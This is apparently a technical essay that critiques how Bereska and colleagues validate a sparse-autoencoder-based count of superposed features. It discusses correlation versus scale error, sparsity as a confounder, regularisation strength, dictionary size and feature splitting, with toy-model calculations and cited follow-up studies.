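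A count based on R² still needs a cut-off, but the cut-off has a clear meaning, and the count would fall if the features interfered too much. Using it would also test whether the quantity Bereska and colleagues measure is the number of features, which their existing test assumes. They compare a number calculated from an SAE with one calculated from the weights by a similar formula. The correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that the SAE step mostly preserves this quantity.

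### Errors of scale

Because r ignores errors of scale, a correlation of 0.94 does not show whether the values of ψ are right. A measure that always returned half the true ψ would still correlate perfectly with it. For a model with 8 features in 5 neurons, where the true ψ is 1.6, that measure would return 0.8, which is below the value at which Bereska and colleagues say superposition begins.

The toy models were well suited to checking the scale, because the entropy of the weights and the entropy of the latents are in the same units. When they explain what went wrong with ψ_Frob, Bereska and colleagues say its values were too small, but they do not give the range of values for the entropy count in their account of the test.

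Three more numbers would answer the question. One is the average absolute error, in features. The others are the slope and intercept of the best straight line through the 100 points, which should be close to 1 and 0. Researchers who prefer a single coefficient could use the concordance correlation, a standard statistic that is lower when the points depart from the line of equality:

2 Cov(a, b) / (Var(a) + Var(b) + (mean of a − mean of b)²)

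Here a is the reference value and b is the measured value. For the measure that always returns half the true value, r is 1 and the concordance correlation is 0.30.

Even with a perfect SAE, the measured count would probably be slightly too low for the sparsest models. At S = 0.999, about 98 per cent of inputs contain no features. If the 10,000 recorded inputs have the same sparsity as the training inputs, only about 200 of them contain any features, and each feature appears about ten times. Chance differences in how often and how strongly the features appear make their shares unequal, which lowers the entropy. For 20 features with columns of equal length, F would average about 18.7. The shortfall is small, but it affects the models that should have the highest counts. Recording more inputs would remove it.

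### The spread of the models

A correlation also depends on how different the tested models are from one another. If a measure equals the truth plus an unrelated error, then:

r = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

Here σ_T is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_E is that of the error. For the same σ_E, r is higher when the true values vary more across the models.

Bereska and colleagues do not report the size of the error, but we can estimate it under simple assumptions. If the reference values of ψ are spread evenly from 1 to 4, σ_T is 0.87, and a correlation of 0.94 implies a σ_E of 0.31, or about 1.6 features in a layer of five neurons. If all the models had a ψ between 2 and 2.5 and the error stayed the same, the correlation would be only 0.42.

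These errors matter when comparing networks, the use that Bereska and colleagues recommend. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the measure would put two toy models that differ by one feature, or 0.2 in ψ, in the wrong order about a third of the time. For models with ψ of 1 and 2, this would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. Several of the effects that Bereska and colleagues report in other networks are large, such as a fall of up to half in F when they apply dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random. Errors like those in the toy test would not undermine a difference of that size, but they could easily reverse a difference of 5 or 10 per cent unless researchers averaged over many SAEs and networks.

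The true spread also depends on how Bereska and colleagues spaced the values of S, which they do not specify. If the values were evenly spaced, only ten of the 100 models would have S above 0.9. A plot of reference values against S would show whether the models cover the range from 1 to 4 evenly or are mostly near one end, with a few very sparse models producing much of the correlation.

The reported margin of ± 0.02 does not account for any of these problems. With 100 models, the usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.94 runs from about 0.91 to 0.96, so the margin is roughly what we would expect from the number of models alone. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that an SAE's benchmark score can be very repeatable without tracking how well the SAE recovers features.

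### Sparsity as a common cause

The most serious weakness, in my reading of the evidence, would be easy to miss in a scatter plot.

All 100 models have the same number of features, the same number of neurons and the same importances. Apart from chance differences in training, only S varies, so S almost entirely determines how many features a model represents. S also determines the activations the SAE receives. Any statistic that varies with S will therefore correlate with the reference values, even if it has nothing to do with counting features.

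A correlation of 0.94 could arise entirely in this way. Suppose that F and the reference value each have a correlation of 0.97 with S and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would then be 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94. The same calculation works for any function of S. Bereska and colleagues do not report the correlation of either F or the reference value with S, so their test does not rule this out, though that is not evidence that F fails.

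Comparing F with trivial baselines would help to settle the matter. One is L0, the average number of latents active on an input, which researchers can calculate from the same SAE. Another is the number of latents that ever fire, which would show whether the entropy formula improves on simple counting. A third, which needs no SAE, is the proportion of inputs on which all five neurons are at zero. If a toy model represents all 20 features, this proportion is S²⁰, or about 12 per cent at S = 0.9 and 82 per cent at S = 0.99. If one of these baselines also had a correlation of 0.94 or −0.94, the entropy count's correlation would be much less impressive.

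A better test would hold S fixed, for example at 0.95, and change the number of represented features by varying how steeply importance falls off, from 0.5ⁱ to equal importance for all features. When importance falls off steeply, representing the last features barely reduces the loss, so the reference value should be lower. A measure that counts features should follow this change even though the sparsity of the inputs stays the same.

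Untrained toy models would provide a useful control. Shi and colleagues describe several controls that researchers have used on SAE scores, including training an SAE on a network with random weights and freezing an SAE's decoder at its random starting values. For the toy test, the experimenter could feed inputs of every sparsity from 0.001 to 0.999 to one random, untrained matrix W. The reference value would stay the same because the weights would not change. If F still rose with S, part of its correlation in the original test would probably come from the inputs.

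Trained models can also help distinguish the two explanations. In the original toy-model experiments with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the Frobenius value stayed close to two features per neuron over a wide range of sparsity because the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. A working SAE-based count should stay flat over the same range, and if it rises, it is tracking the sparsity of the inputs.

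## Regularisation strength and sparsity

The correlation of 0.94 in the 100-model test comes from SAEs trained with a single L1 coefficient, λ = 0.1. Researchers studying a real network have no reference value for choosing λ, so the measure has to work over a range of values. Bereska and colleagues therefore repeated the toy test with λ from 0.001 to 10. The correlation stayed high over most of that range and dropped at λ = 10, where the penalty suppresses the features.

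Because r ignores scale, a stable correlation does not imply a stable count. Bereska and colleagues report how the correlation changes with λ in this test, but not how F does. They also attribute the failure at λ = 10 to a limit of SAE training, not of the measure. That diagnosis is reasonable, but the measure can't be computed without an SAE, so anyone who uses it has the same problem.

### How the penalty changes the count

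For a latent of length 1, the penalty lowers the best activation from the projection dᵢ·r to dᵢ·r − λ/2, or to zero if the projection is smaller than λ/2. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger fraction. At λ = 0.1, a projection of 1 shrinks by 5 per cent and a projection of 0.1 shrinks by half.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same subtraction and looked for its effects in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the SAE's reconstructions were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the original activations. They then retrained the decoders without the penalty to see how much each latent had to grow. Weak latents grew by the largest factor, as the derivation implies. Frequently active latents also grew more than rare ones, which the derivation does not explain because a feature's frequency cancels out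 of it. So in practice, λ probably changes the shares pᵢ according to both strength and frequency.

To see the effect on F, take the toy model used earlier to compare reference values, in which five columns of W have squared length 1, five have 0.5 and ten have 0.05. Suppose that the features occur one at a time and equally often, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the SAE has one latent of length 1 along each feature direction. If every latent takes its best activation, its average when its feature is present is:

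(ℓ − λ/2)² / 2ℓ

Here ℓ is the length of the feature's column, and the average is zero if ℓ is below λ/2. The shares then give these counts:

| λ | Latents that ever fire | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 15.1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5.0 |

F falls by half between λ = 0 and λ = 1, although the network is the same in every row and the SAE always has the right directions. If F falls by a similar proportion in other toy models, their ranking will stay the same, so a correlation could be stable even though the count changes with λ.

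Bereska and colleagues instead use the formula zᵢ = |dᵢ·r| / λ, under which changing λ would multiply every activation by the same factor. That factor would cancel in the shares, so F would not depend on λ for a given set of directions. As λ approaches zero, the division makes the activations grow without limit, whereas the subtraction leaves the full projection, which gives the best reconstruction. A large λ only makes latents small under the division but switches them off under the subtraction, which is consistent with the failure at λ = 10.

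A different penalty, λ times the sum of squared activations, does lead to division, because the best activation is then dᵢ·r/(1 + λ). That penalty never sets a latent to exactly zero, so it would not produce a sparse code.

Some newer SAE designs avoid the subtraction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the L1 penalty helps to determine which latents are active but biases the estimate of how active they are, so their design separates the two tasks. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) introduced the refitting test that Bal later repeated. Both tests showed shrinkage with the L1 penalty but not with TopK. In Bal's test, with λ = 0.1, refitting removed 91 per cent of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction error. Computing F from a TopK SAE would avoid this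 bias, but the researcher would then have to choose k.

### The point at which latents vanish

Bereska and colleagues do not fix the lengths of their latents' directions. Because the encoder and decoder share weights, training can also lower the penalty by shortening the vectors. The simplest case has one feature, one latent and no bias. Let the activation be x = fu, where u is a direction of length 1 and f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the latent's weight vector be cu. The latent's activation is then cf and the reconstruction is c²fu. Since f² averages 1/3 and f averages 1/2, the loss is:

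L = ⅓(1 − c²)² + λc/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

λ = (8/3) c(1 − c²)

At λ = 0.1 the useful solution is c ≈ 0.98, and the SAE reproduces 96 per cent of the feature's strength. The right-hand side peaks at about 1.03, when c ≈ 0.58. For any larger λ, no non-zero c is stationary and the loss rises steadily with c, so training shrinks the latent to zero. For λ between about 0.73 and 1.03, a non-zero solution exists, but c = 0 has a lower loss.

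If the feature is present on only some inputs, both terms of the loss shrink by the same factor, so the threshold is the same for rare and common features. The threshold does grow with the feature's strength. It is 1.03ℓ for a column of length ℓ, so the ten weakest features in the example would vanish at λ ≈ 0.23.

A λ of 10 is almost ten times the threshold for a feature of full strength. With every latent at zero, F is undefined because the total activation is zero.

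The exact threshold depends on whether the training code sums or averages each term of the loss. The loss above follows Bereska and colleagues in summing the squared error over neurons and the penalty over latents, but code often averages one or both. With 5 neurons and 40 latents, averaging only the error lowers the threshold from 1.03 to 0.21, and averaging both terms raises it to 8.2. Wright and Sharkey averaged the error over the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M and used a coefficient of 0.002, which is equivalent to 1.02 when the error is summed. Values of λ from different papers are therefore not comparable until we know how each paper defines the loss.

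### The same λ on different networks

Even with identical code, the same λ can regularise two networks differently. Suppose that one network's activations are s times as large as another's but otherwise the same. If we also multiply the latents' activations by s, the loss becomes:

‖sx − sx′‖² + λ Σᵢ s|zᵢ| = s² ( ‖x − x′‖² + (λ/s) Σᵢ |zᵢ| )

The factor s² in front does not affect which solution is best, so multiplying the activations by s has the same effect as dividing λ by s.

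In the example with 20 features, halving the activations at λ = 0.1 has the same effect on F as doubling λ to 0.2. F falls by 11 per cent, from 15.1 to 13.3, even though both networks represent the same features in the same directions. The toy test was unlikely to expose this problem because training keeps the represented columns near length 1 in all the models.

This matters because Bereska and colleagues recommend F for comparing networks under identical SAE settings. In their largest application, they compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. They used λ = 0.1 throughout, and their SAE settings do not include rescaling the activations. F roughly doubled in some networks and fell by up to 60 per cent in others. Scale alone probably does not explain changes that large, since in the 20-feature example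 the activations would have to shrink tenfold to reduce F by 46 per cent. It could explain some of the smaller changes if adversarial training changes the size of activations. Rescaling the activations before fitting the SAEs would be an easy way to check.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe such a rescaling, which multiplies each dataset by a constant so that the average length of an activation vector is √N. The stated aim is to make λ mean the same thing for language models of different sizes. The penalty also multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction, so an SAE with separate encoder and decoder weights cannot lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate.

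Rescaling does not make the SAEs equally sparse. With λ = 5 and 131,072 latents each, the average number of active latents, L0, was 39 in a one-layer model. In a four-layer model, it was 70 for one layer's neurons and 33 for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Anthropic also found that L0 could change by 30 per cent while the reconstruction error and the L1 term barely changed. Some of the variation in L0 may reflect real differences between the layers, so equalising it would not necessarily make a comparison fairer. A comparison of feature counts should at least report L0 and the reconstruction error alongside F.

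### Recovery of the individual features

Whether an SAE finds the right features depends heavily on its sparsity setting. Bal tested this on the toy model with 32 features and 8 neurons, which represents 22 features well. He trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations, using four values of λ and four of k, with three random starts for each. He counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with the feature's direction.

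| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

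Within each type of SAE, the setting with the best reconstruction has the worst recovery. A researcher who chose k by reconstruction error alone would pick 13 and find almost none of the features. The worst result is no better than chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match about 11 per cent of the features at this cosine.

The layer's width helps to explain the pattern. If the directions in a dictionary surround the origin, eight latents at a time are enough to build any point in an eight-dimensional space, whatever the features are. An SAE that can use nine or 13 latents per input therefore gains little by aligning them with the features. With only four, aligning them is more efficient, because an average input contains 1.1 of the 22 features.

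A later run makes the exact figures less certain. Bal retrained the SAEs with k = 4 and k = 13 using code that gives identical results each time it runs on the same system. With k = 13, the new SAE recovered 18 of the 22 features (82 per cent), up from 11 per cent. Bal attributes this to the new code converging to different weights. However, the original three runs had a standard deviation of only 6 percentage points, so I suspect something else also changed. The low recovery at small λ does not depend on this SAE, but nobody has rerun those settings.

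Bal did not compute F, so we cannot compare the count with recovery directly. However, the two tests' ranges of λ overlap. Bereska and colleagues list no failure at the low end of their sweep, which goes down to 0.001, while Bal's SAEs recovered only 15 per cent of the features at 0.003. The tests used toy models and dictionaries of different sizes, so this is only suggestive. But if F ranks toy models correctly when most of the latents miss the features, the correct ranking cannot come from finding those features. That would make it more likely that input sparsity drives both F and the reference value. Scoring recovery on the same SAEs that produced the correlation would be an easy way to find out.

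### Matched latents that never fire

Bal found that 17 of 22 latents were silent in a poor SAE (k = 13) and 2 of 22 in a good one (k = 4). For each feature, he took the latent with the highest absolute cosine and presented 500 inputs that contained only that feature.

In his abstract, Bal describes the 17 features as having passed the 0.90 bar, but an SAE of this kind recovered only two or three of the 22 features, and in his detailed account he identifies just one of the 17 as passing. Most of the others were poor matches. In the retrained SAEs, which give a fairer comparison, 3 of the 18 latents that passed the bar never fired at k = 13, and 2 of 22 never fired at k = 4. Silent matches therefore occur even at very high cosines, but these numbers are too small to show that they are more common in the worse SAE.

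All five silent matches come from opposite pairs, in which the latent fires for only one of the two features. Forcing such a latent to a negative value still raised the other feature in the toy model's output, so someone could use the latent to add that feature but not to detect it.

The reconstruction error is evidence against Bal's conclusion that the SAE learned one latent for each pair. If no latent reconstructed a feature that has length 1 and is present on 5 per cent of inputs, the error would rise by about 0.017. Missing two such features would add 0.033, three times the total error of the original SAE with k = 4, so other latents must fire for these features. The matching procedure leaves out those latents because it keeps only the one with the highest absolute cosine. Requiring a positive cosine might find them, and F would include them in any case.

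Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. He wrote eight prompts about each of 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and cartography, and eight that were not about it. He took the difference between the two groups' average activations as the concept's direction. Because these directions are only estimates, he lowered the matching threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a latent that met it, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept's prompts. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate of such failures runs from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent. The other 76 concepts may be missing from the dictionary, or the prompts may have given poor directions.

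### Too few active latents

Bal's best setting, k = 4, still allows more latents than the 1.1 features in an average input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied the opposite error, an L0 below the true number of active features. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so L0 does not have to be a whole number.

Their smallest test has five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space, so there is no superposition. Each feature is present on 40 per cent of inputs, which gives a true L0 of 2. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct directions, but during training the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. When the first feature instead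 tended to be absent if the others were present, this component was negative. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

A mixed latent can partly reconstruct a feature whose own latent has to stay off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example with two features and one active latent. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs, both features occur together on another 40 per cent, and neither occurs on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when present. With the correct directions, the SAE fails to reconstruct one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.40. If the first latent instead points along a mixture of the two features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises slightly when feature 1 is alone but falls much more when both are present. The average error is then 0.15.

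They also prove that for perpendicular features and an SAE without biases, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows. The proof does not fully match their experiments. It implies that latents should pick up positive components from any features that occur together, even uncorrelated ones, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing without correlation and negative mixing when the correlation was negative. Their mixing probably followed the correlations because they had a decoder bias, which can supply a feature's average contribution and leave the latents to fit only deviations from it.

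A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with the correct L0 again learned the true features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent mixed features together. The SAE with an L0 of 5 still had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary at the same L0 (4.88). Reconstruction error is therefore misleading on both sides of the true L0, since it favours the wrong dictionary here when L0 is too low and favours using too many latents in Bal's test.

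A feature count could easily miss this kind of failure. In the five-feature test, the SAE with an L0 of 1.8 still has five latents, each active mainly for a different feature. If the latents have similar shares of the total activation, F is close to the correct value of 5, even though four of the five directions are wrong.

These results also make it difficult to replace the L1 penalty with TopK in a test like that of Bereska and colleagues. The number of represented features active on each input ranges from about five in their densest models to 0.02 in their sparsest. A single k would be too low for some models or far too high for others, while a fixed λ at least lets L0 vary. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, may be a better option. In the 50-feature test, they had an L0 close to the true 11 across a wide range of penalty coefficients.

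For language models the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and varied L0. One sign was the average absolute cosine between pairs of latent directions. In the toy tests, this was lowest at the true L0, because mixing the same feature into many latents makes them more alike. The other sign was how well a simple classifier limited to a few latents performed on more than 100 classification tasks. In both models, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, and the average cosine rose sharply when L0 was slightly lower than that. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

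That the two signs agree is decent evidence that very low L0 harms these SAEs, but it does not establish 200 as the true number of active features. In one Gemma layer, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend this measure mainly for ruling out bad settings. The classification tasks show which SAEs are useful for a chosen set of concepts, and the most useful SAE need not have one latent per feature. The best L0 may also be quite different for a smaller model such as Pythia-70M, where Bereska and colleagues obtained their count of 5,600 from a public SAE. To learn how much that count depends on sparsity, researchers would have to train SAEs on the same layer at several values of L0 and compute F for each.

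## Dictionary size and the scale of the toy model

A researcher also has to choose the dictionary size, D, without a known answer to check it against. D affects F more directly than λ does, because F is a count of latents and D is the number available.

### How splitting changes the count

Suppose a feature accounts for a share p of the total activation, and a larger SAE splits that feature equally among m latents. If the total activation stays the same, the entropy rises by p log m, so F grows by a factor of m^p.

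If every feature splits into m equal latents, F becomes m times as large. If only one of four equal features splits in two, F rises from 4 to 4 × 2^(1/4), or about 4.76. Splitting a rare feature barely changes F. Splitting a feature with a share of 0.001 into ten equal latents would raise F by only 0.2 per cent, while the same split of a feature with a share of 0.2 would raise it by 58 per cent.

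F can never exceed D, so a small dictionary limits it. Bereska and colleagues varied D from 2 to 32 times the number of neurons in their toy model, which had five neurons and 20 features, giving dictionaries of 10 to 160 latents. The correlation with the reference values was stable over most of the range, but fell when the dictionary was too small for the features and when it was large enough for them to split.

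With 10 latents, ψ cannot exceed 2, although the reference values should go up to about 4. Suppose an SAE gave the right value up to 2, and gave 2 for every model with a higher reference value. If the reference values were spread evenly from 1 to 4, two thirds of the models would have the same measured value, but r would still be 0.78.

With 160 latents, splitting does not necessarily lower the correlation. If every feature in every model split into eight equal latents, F would be eight times too high, but r would not change. The correlation would fall if the SAE used all its latents for every model. A model with five features would then have 32 latents per feature, a model with 20 would have eight, and F would be close to 160 for both. The lower correlation at large dictionary sizes therefore suggests that features split more in some models than in others. The high correlation at other sizes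 doesn't rule out splitting.

### The sparse parity experiment

Bereska and colleagues examined splitting more closely in a small network that learns multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 15 bits. Three of the bits, exactly one of which is on, indicate which of three tasks is active. The other 12 are data bits, four for each task. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the active task's four data bits are on, and 0 otherwise.

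The network has one hidden layer of 64 neurons and a single output. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on the hidden layer with 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as many latents as neurons, and with λ at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They used five random seeds, with three SAEs per configuration. They capped the dictionary at 1,024 latents, which is 16 times 64, so the cap excluded none of these sizes.

With λ at 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with λ at 0.01 it was still growing at the largest size. At λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely, so the flat curve there is uninformative. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They interpret the plateau as a sign that F measures the network's own structure, and the growth at λ = 0.01 as feature splitting.

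They chose this task because its ground truth "bounds the number of meaningful features", but they do not state the bound. In the toy model, each entry of the input is a feature by construction, whereas the parity network's features depend on how it computes the parities. It could represent the 15 input bits, the three parities, or the 48 combinations of a task and a pattern of its four bits. Even 48 is not a strict limit, because the network could also represent coarser properties such as the parity of two bits.

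A count as high as 500 would almost certainly include fragments or artefacts, since at most 48 distinctions between inputs matter to the task's answer. But we cannot determine from the task whether 15 or 40 is correct, so we have no reference value for the height of a plateau.

### What a plateau proves

A plateau can reflect the true number of features, as Conjecture's researchers found in artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. Their SAEs recovered nearly all the features when the dictionary was between one and eight times the true size, and surplus latents tended to die (stop firing on any input). Dictionaries no larger than the true number of features almost never had dead latents. The largest dictionary with no dead latents at the largest possible penalty was also close in size to the true number of features.

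The method was less useful on a small language model. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and the tentative figure of over 100,000 features came from this result. The researchers later suspected that they had severely undertrained those SAEs.

The penalty can also make F level off at the wrong value. At λ = 1, it keeps a latent of length 1 inactive for any property with a strength below 0.5, however large the dictionary is. In the 20-feature example used earlier to show the effect of λ, F was 15.1 at λ = 0.1 and 8.2 at λ = 1. If additional latents stayed inactive at both settings, F would level off at a different value for each λ, even though the network is the same.

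In the SAEs of Bereska and colleagues, the penalty also discourages exact copies of a latent. The encoder and decoder share weights, so m copies can replace one latent of length c if each has length c/√m. The reconstruction is the same, but the total activation is √m times as large. Two copies therefore incur a 41 per cent larger penalty than a single latent, which pushes training towards removing one of them. The extra penalty is proportional to λ, which fits the growth at λ = 0.01 and the plateau at λ = 0.1.

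But this penalty applies only if the copies fire together. If two latents each fire for a feature in a different half of its contexts, their total activation can be the same as a single latent's. A plateau is therefore better evidence against redundant copies than against latents that divide a feature by context.

Other details of training affect how many latents stay alive. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90 per cent of latents died in TopK SAEs without countermeasures, even though these SAEs have no L1 penalty. Only 7 per cent died in an SAE with 16 million latents when the encoder was initialised as the transpose of the decoder and a second loss trained dead latents on the remaining error. If a count stopped growing because new latents died, it would look as if it had converged.

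A penalty on the weights can have a similar effect. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), such a penalty reduced most latents to zero, even though a fixed k set the number active on each input. It also made the features more reproducible across random seeds. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from shrinking the effective dictionary, and that an unregularised SAE with 1,500 latents would learn largely the same features.

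F can level off even while an SAE continues to find real features. Suppose that all features are equally strong when present and that the i-th most common occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i². A perfect SAE that has found the 100 most common features gives an F of 4.8. Once it has found the 1,000 most common, F is 5.1, and F would never exceed 5.2 however many more it found. If frequencies fall as 1/i instead, F rises from 40 to 180 as the SAE goes from 100 features to 1,000. Bereska and colleagues report a power law for the importance of features in Pythia-70M, so the value at which F levels off in that model will depend on how steep the law is.

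It is circular to choose λ because it produces a plateau and then cite the plateau as evidence that F is correct. Independent evidence has to show that the plateau's height depends on the network. Bereska and colleagues used three tasks throughout the parity experiment, but a researcher could increase the number to 6 or 12 while keeping four bits per task. If each task needs its own features, the plateau should rise roughly in proportion, provided that the network is wide enough to learn them all. If the plateau stayed at the same height, that would suggest the SAE settings determine it.

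### What growth proves

The growth at λ = 0.01 also has more than one possible explanation. Bereska and colleagues attribute it to splitting, which implies that the SAE first found the features and then divided them. But an SAE can use more latents in a larger dictionary without having found the features.

This happened in a much larger test by Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The data contained 256 features in 64 dimensions, the same ratio as 20 features in five neurons. Plascencia trained L1 autoencoders with 128, 256 and 512 latents and five penalties, in 3,500 runs. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and no run recovered all the features. Even in the best setting, the autoencoders matched fewer than 5 per cent of the features on average.

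The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed the data almost perfectly, using far too many latents at once. In one comparison, inputs contained six features on average, but an SAE with 256 latents activated about 78 latents per input, and one with 512 activated about 120. Only 5 of the 20 larger SAEs had any feature with two closely aligned latents, so most of this increase was not feature splitting in the usual sense.

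These wrong solutions were very stable. Within a setting, all 20 random starts ended with losses that agreed to three decimal places. Training for 400,000 updates instead of 200,000 raised the median cosine between a feature and its nearest latent only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia does not report F, but if the 256 latents in such an SAE had similar shares of the total activation, F would be close to 256, the true number of features, even though almost none of the latents would match a feature.

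The penalties in this test were weak compared with those in the parity experiment. Plascencia's loss contains half the squared error, so the strongest coefficient, 0.01, corresponds to λ = 0.02 in the loss of Bereska and colleagues. The features in this test are also stronger than those of the toy model, which weakens the penalty further. The result therefore doesn't show that an SAE with λ = 0.1 would fail, but it might, because the strongest penalty in the sweep gave worse alignment and denser codes than the next strongest.

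F can also grow with dictionary size because a larger dictionary recovers more real features. Peng and colleagues proved that, if their assumptions about features hold and the sparsity setting is right, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common features, and a larger one adds rarer ones. If a language model represents more features than the dictionary has latents, F should keep growing as the dictionary grows, even with a perfect SAE.

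They tested this by training TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in each of the five larger SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Few would have reappeared if larger dictionaries mainly divided the old features into fragments. More common features were more likely to persist.

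The SAEs also showed some splitting. In one of the models, the best latent for text beginning with the letter "a" became a poorer detector as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. But the larger SAEs also had more active latents per input, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same number. The apparent effect of dictionary size may therefore be partly an effect of L0, which also changes with D when λ is fixed.

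These results make it hard to interpret a growing count on its own. The SAE seems to be finding more features when the old latents remain and new directions appear, and splitting features when several similar latents replace an old one. F doesn't record this difference because it depends only on the shares.

### Comparisons under identical settings

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on dictionary size. They argue that comparisons remain valid if researchers analyse all the networks with the same SAE settings, because changing the settings shifts all the counts systematically.

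We can write the measured count as the true count multiplied by an inflation factor. The ratio of two networks' measured counts is then correct only if both networks have the same factor. Their ranking is correct even if the factors differ, as long as that difference doesn't outweigh the difference in true counts.

Identical settings do not guarantee either condition. Suppose one network has 10 equal features, another has 12, and each network's SAE has 40 latents. If the first SAE splits each feature into four latents and the second splits each into three, the measured counts are 40 and 36, so the network with fewer features gets the higher count. Splitting could easily go further in that network, because having fewer features leaves more latents to spare.

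The settings are also less uniform when networks differ in width. In their study of adversarial training, Bereska and colleagues made every dictionary four times as wide as the layer, so an SAE for an 8-neuron layer had 32 latents and one for a 512-neuron layer had 2,048. This ratio prevents ψ from exceeding 4 in either layer.

Adversarial training tended to reduce F in narrow networks and increase it in wide ones. If the narrow networks already had a ψ close to 4 before adversarial training, F had little room to grow. This limit on ψ can't explain why F fell, but it could have hidden increases in some of the narrow networks. Repeating the measurements with dictionaries 8 and 16 times the width would show whether the pattern holds.

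This check would be useful for any comparison based on F. A difference between two networks that keeps its sign over several dictionary sizes is much better evidence than one measured at a single size. The comparison could hold even if the absolute counts changed with D, as long as the curves for the two networks did not cross.

### The range of model sizes

Bereska and colleagues also kept the toy models small, varying the number of input features only from 8 to 32. The correlation fell in toy models that were "too small or too large to train reliably". They regard the drop as a limitation of the toy models rather than of the measure.

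Unreliable training may not fully explain the results for the small models. If the bottleneck stayed at five neurons, which is not reported, a model with 8 features can only have a ψ between 1 and 1.6. Suppose the reference values were spread evenly over the available range and the measurement error stayed at about 0.31, the value estimated earlier from the main test. Then r would be only 0.49. For models with 32 features, whose ψ could reach 6.4, it would be 0.98. The correlation could therefore change greatly with model size even if the measure were equally accurate throughout.

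Adding input features also doesn't guarantee that a model represents more of them. If importance still falls as 0.7ⁱ, the first of 32 features is weighted about 63,000 times as heavily in the loss as the last. With 8 features, the ratio is only 12. The larger models therefore have many features that barely affect the loss, so training puts very little pressure on the model to represent them. Equal importances, or a slower decline, would test larger feature counts more directly.

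Even a toy model with 32 features is much smaller than the networks where researchers want to use F. The Pythia-70M layer with a count of 5,600 has 512 neurons, and its SAE has 32,768 latents. Plascencia's results suggest that difficulties can appear at much smaller scales, although the weak penalties may be partly responsible.

### When the reference value is wrong

Larger and sparser toy models are also harder to train, which affects the reference value itself. The clearest evidence is from Bal, who trained models with 20 neurons and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. He used seven sparsity levels from 0 to 0.99, with three random starts for each combination, and classified every feature as dedicated, superposed or dropped.

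The 20-feature models are the control mentioned earlier. At S = 0.99, 82 per cent of their features looked superposed after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. At S = 0.95, about 8 per cent looked superposed after 1,500 steps.

A model that hasn't finished training appears to have superposition because its feature directions start out random. On the original feature dimensionality score, 20 random directions in 20 dimensions average about 0.5, the same as each feature in an opposite pair. Training has to push the directions apart, which takes longer for rare features. Bal noticed the error only because a converged control could not have produced that result. With 40 or more features, some superposition is expected, so the same error could be mistaken for a real finding.

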